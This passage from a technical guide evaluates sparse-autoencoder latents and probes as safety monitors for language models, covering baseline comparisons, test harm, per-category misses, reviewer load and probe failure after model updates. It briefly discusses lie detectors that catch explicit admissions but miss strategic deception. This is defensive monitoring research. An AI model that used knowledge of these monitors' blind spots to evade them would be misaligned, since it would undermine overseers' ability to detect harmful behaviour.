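These are reasonable worries about which research to fund, but they matter little to a developer choosing a detector for a known target, who can use any detector that performs well enough. Auditors, however, are often trying to understand the model, so the fair way to judge a feature in an audit is to compare what they find with it to what they find without it.

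The simplest alternative to a latent may be a list of keywords, a word-frequency classifier, a linear probe or a short prompt to a small language model. Simple methods can work surprisingly well. On Ivanova and colleagues' seven main tasks, word-frequency classifiers and all three kinds of probe did better on average on unfamiliar data than any version of the GPT-5.2 monitor. Seven tasks are too few to establish a ranking, and the classifiers had far more labelled examples than the monitor.

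Both detectors should run on the same cases at thresholds fixed in advance, and the comparison should include the cost of running them. Vickers and colleagues account for this cost with a quantity called test harm. The developer decides how many texts would be worth checking with a perfect detector to find one true case, then subtracts one hit from the net benefit for every batch of that size.

Suppose a language model that reads every text has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In the same million texts it gives 90 hits and about 1,000 false alarms. If a hit is worth 100 false alarms, its net benefit is 80, compared with 60 for the latent. If the developer would run the language model on up to 100,000 texts to find one case, its test harm is 10 hits per million, and it still wins with 70. If the limit is 20,000 texts, the harm is 50 hits, leaving 30, and the latent is the better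 choice. (The latent's own test harm is small if the SAE adds little computation.)

A comparison of detectors is reliable only if the test data is good. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and then fail on strategic deception. On such a benchmark, a keyword search would look like an excellent alternative that needs little compute.

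### 5. Map the kinds of case it misses

As with the two mammal detectors, a latent can miss whole categories of input even when its average recall looks acceptable. Suppose the 100 test cases consist of ten kinds of harmful request, with ten examples of each. A latent with 70% recall might catch about seven examples of each kind, or all the examples of seven kinds and none of the other three.

The developer should calculate recall separately for each topic, language, text length and style of wording. Ten examples of each kind are enough to reveal one that the detector always misses. If recall were 70% for every kind, the chance of missing all ten examples of a given kind would be about 6 in a million. But catching all ten doesn't show that the detector is reliable for that kind, because the miss rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

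Knowing which kinds of requests a latent misses is useful even if the latent is unchanged. A developer who knows that it misses malware requests can add a second detector for those, or correct the label from "harmful requests" to "requests about illegal drugs" so that nobody relies on it for anything else. No list of kinds is complete, so people who haven't seen the list should also write new test cases. If each new batch reveals another kind of request that the detector misses, the developer doesn't yet know enough about its misses.

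### 6. Check that reviewers can handle the alarms

A detector's alarms are useful only if someone reads them. At a threshold of 0, the latent raises 1,080 alarms per million texts. If a service handles a million texts a day and each alarm takes five minutes to check, reviewing them all takes 90 hours a day, which is work for about eleven full-time reviewers.

Four reviewers could read 384 alarms in an eight-hour day. If they picked alarms at random, they would see about 25 of the 70 true cases, so the system's real recall would be 25% instead of 70%. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts the alarms to 466, and the same four people would see about 51 true cases. Reading the alarms in order of score would give them about 58. When there are too few reviewers to read every alarm, raising the threshold or sorting the alarms by score can catch more true cases, even though a higher threshold lowers the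 detector's own recall.

Reviewers also make mistakes, especially when 14 of every 15 alarms are false. A trial run should therefore include known true cases among the detector's alarms. If reviewers dismiss a fifth of these cases, the system's recall is a fifth lower than the detector's, even when they read every alarm.

### 7. Retest after changes

A detector reads activations from one model, and developers often update, fine-tune and compress their models. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set linear probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then swapped in updated versions of the models without changing the probes or thresholds. In 18 comparisons covering 16 public updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

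AUROC barely changed when the false-positive rate did, moving by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of prompts and the AUROC stay the same, but many harmless prompts now exceed the old threshold. Shire and Kim restored the false-positive rate by setting a new threshold on stored harmless prompts, which needed no new labels. This doesn't measure recall, so the developer also has to rerun the detector on prompts known to be harmful.

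In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that fine-tuning often made probes unreliable, especially those for personal data. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, mostly left probes intact. Duan recommends retesting by default after fine-tuning. Skipping the retest after quantization would be risky, however, because Duan's criteria are based on AUROC and flagged none of the 18 comparisons by Shire and Kim.

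SAE latents can change under quantization even when the model seems unharmed. For *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), Duan ran the same text through Gemma 2 2B before and after rounding its weights, with the SAE unchanged. A latent "survived" if its values before and after had a correlation above 0.9. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower value is better:

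| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Latents that survived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits the model predicted text slightly better than before, but nearly a fifth of the latents had changed noticeably. Latents with low peak activations were affected most. At 6 bits, only 5% of the quarter with the lowest peaks survived, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest.

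These figures don't directly measure lost recall. At 6 bits, every latent that failed the test still had a correlation of at least 0.5, and some might work well enough with a new threshold. Duan also used the simplest form of rounding, and more careful methods may do less damage. But the test excluded latents that fire on 0.1% of tokens or fewer, which could include most of those a safety team cares about.

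Pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, can stop latents from activating. According to *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), removing the smallest half of the weights in Gemma 3 1B cut the average number of active latents per token from 11.4 to 4.5. Wanda, a pruning method that also accounts for the size of each weight's input activations, left the average at 11.0.

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) found the same contrast on four models. Removing the smallest half of the weights in Gemma 2 2B lowered a score for how well the SAE preserved the model's predictions only from 0.989 to 0.964 in the middle layers. But the score on a test of whether removing a concept's latents affects only that concept fell from 0.042 to 0.009. Pruning with the Wanda method did much less damage. Consistent with this, an earlier study that used only Wanda, *On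 the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025), found a slight loss.

The evidence is weaker for detection than for interventions of that kind. In the 2026 study, the average rate of absorption in Gemma 2 2B hardly changed under any of the pruning methods, and absorption was the only test that directly measured whether latents fire when they should. The studies do show that a good overall score, for the model or for the SAE, can't replace a test of the particular latent.

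Retesting a latent after an update takes little work if the developer keeps the original cases. Suppose the latent caught 70 of 100 true cases before the update and catches 60 afterwards. Two separate samples could easily differ that much by chance. But if both results come from the same 100 cases, the developer can count how many the latent lost and gained. If it lost 12 and gained 2, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The lost cases also show which kinds of text the update affected. The developer also needs to retest when users start writing differently, using newly collected cases because the stored ones don't reflect the change.

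### One feature in four jobs

The table shows how suitable the latent with 70% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate is for four jobs. The figures for blocking and filtering are based on 1 text in 10,000 containing the concept. If it were 1 in 100, seven of every eight blocked texts would be harmful, and blocking might be acceptable where a mistake does users little harm. The audit figure is valid only if misses are independent, and the figure for certifying absence is based on a 10% prior probability that the behaviour is present. Both also depend on recall being 70% for the behaviour in question.

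| Job | What the job needs | What the feature provides | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking single cases | High precision, because every false alarm affects a user | About 14 harmless texts blocked for each harmful one, while 30 of 100 harmful texts get through | Unsuitable |
| Filtering for a second check | High recall, and few enough alarms to check | Only 1,080 checks per million texts, but 30 of 100 harmful texts never reach the second check | Too many misses alone; useful beside another filter if it catches what that filter misses |
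| Auditing a model | At least one hit that someone can confirm | A 97% chance of a hit in three episodes of the behaviour | Suitable, with a second method to confirm hits |
| Certifying absence | Recall of about 99% on the kind of case in question, to get below 0.1% | Silence lowers the suspicion from 10% to 3.2% | Unsuitable |
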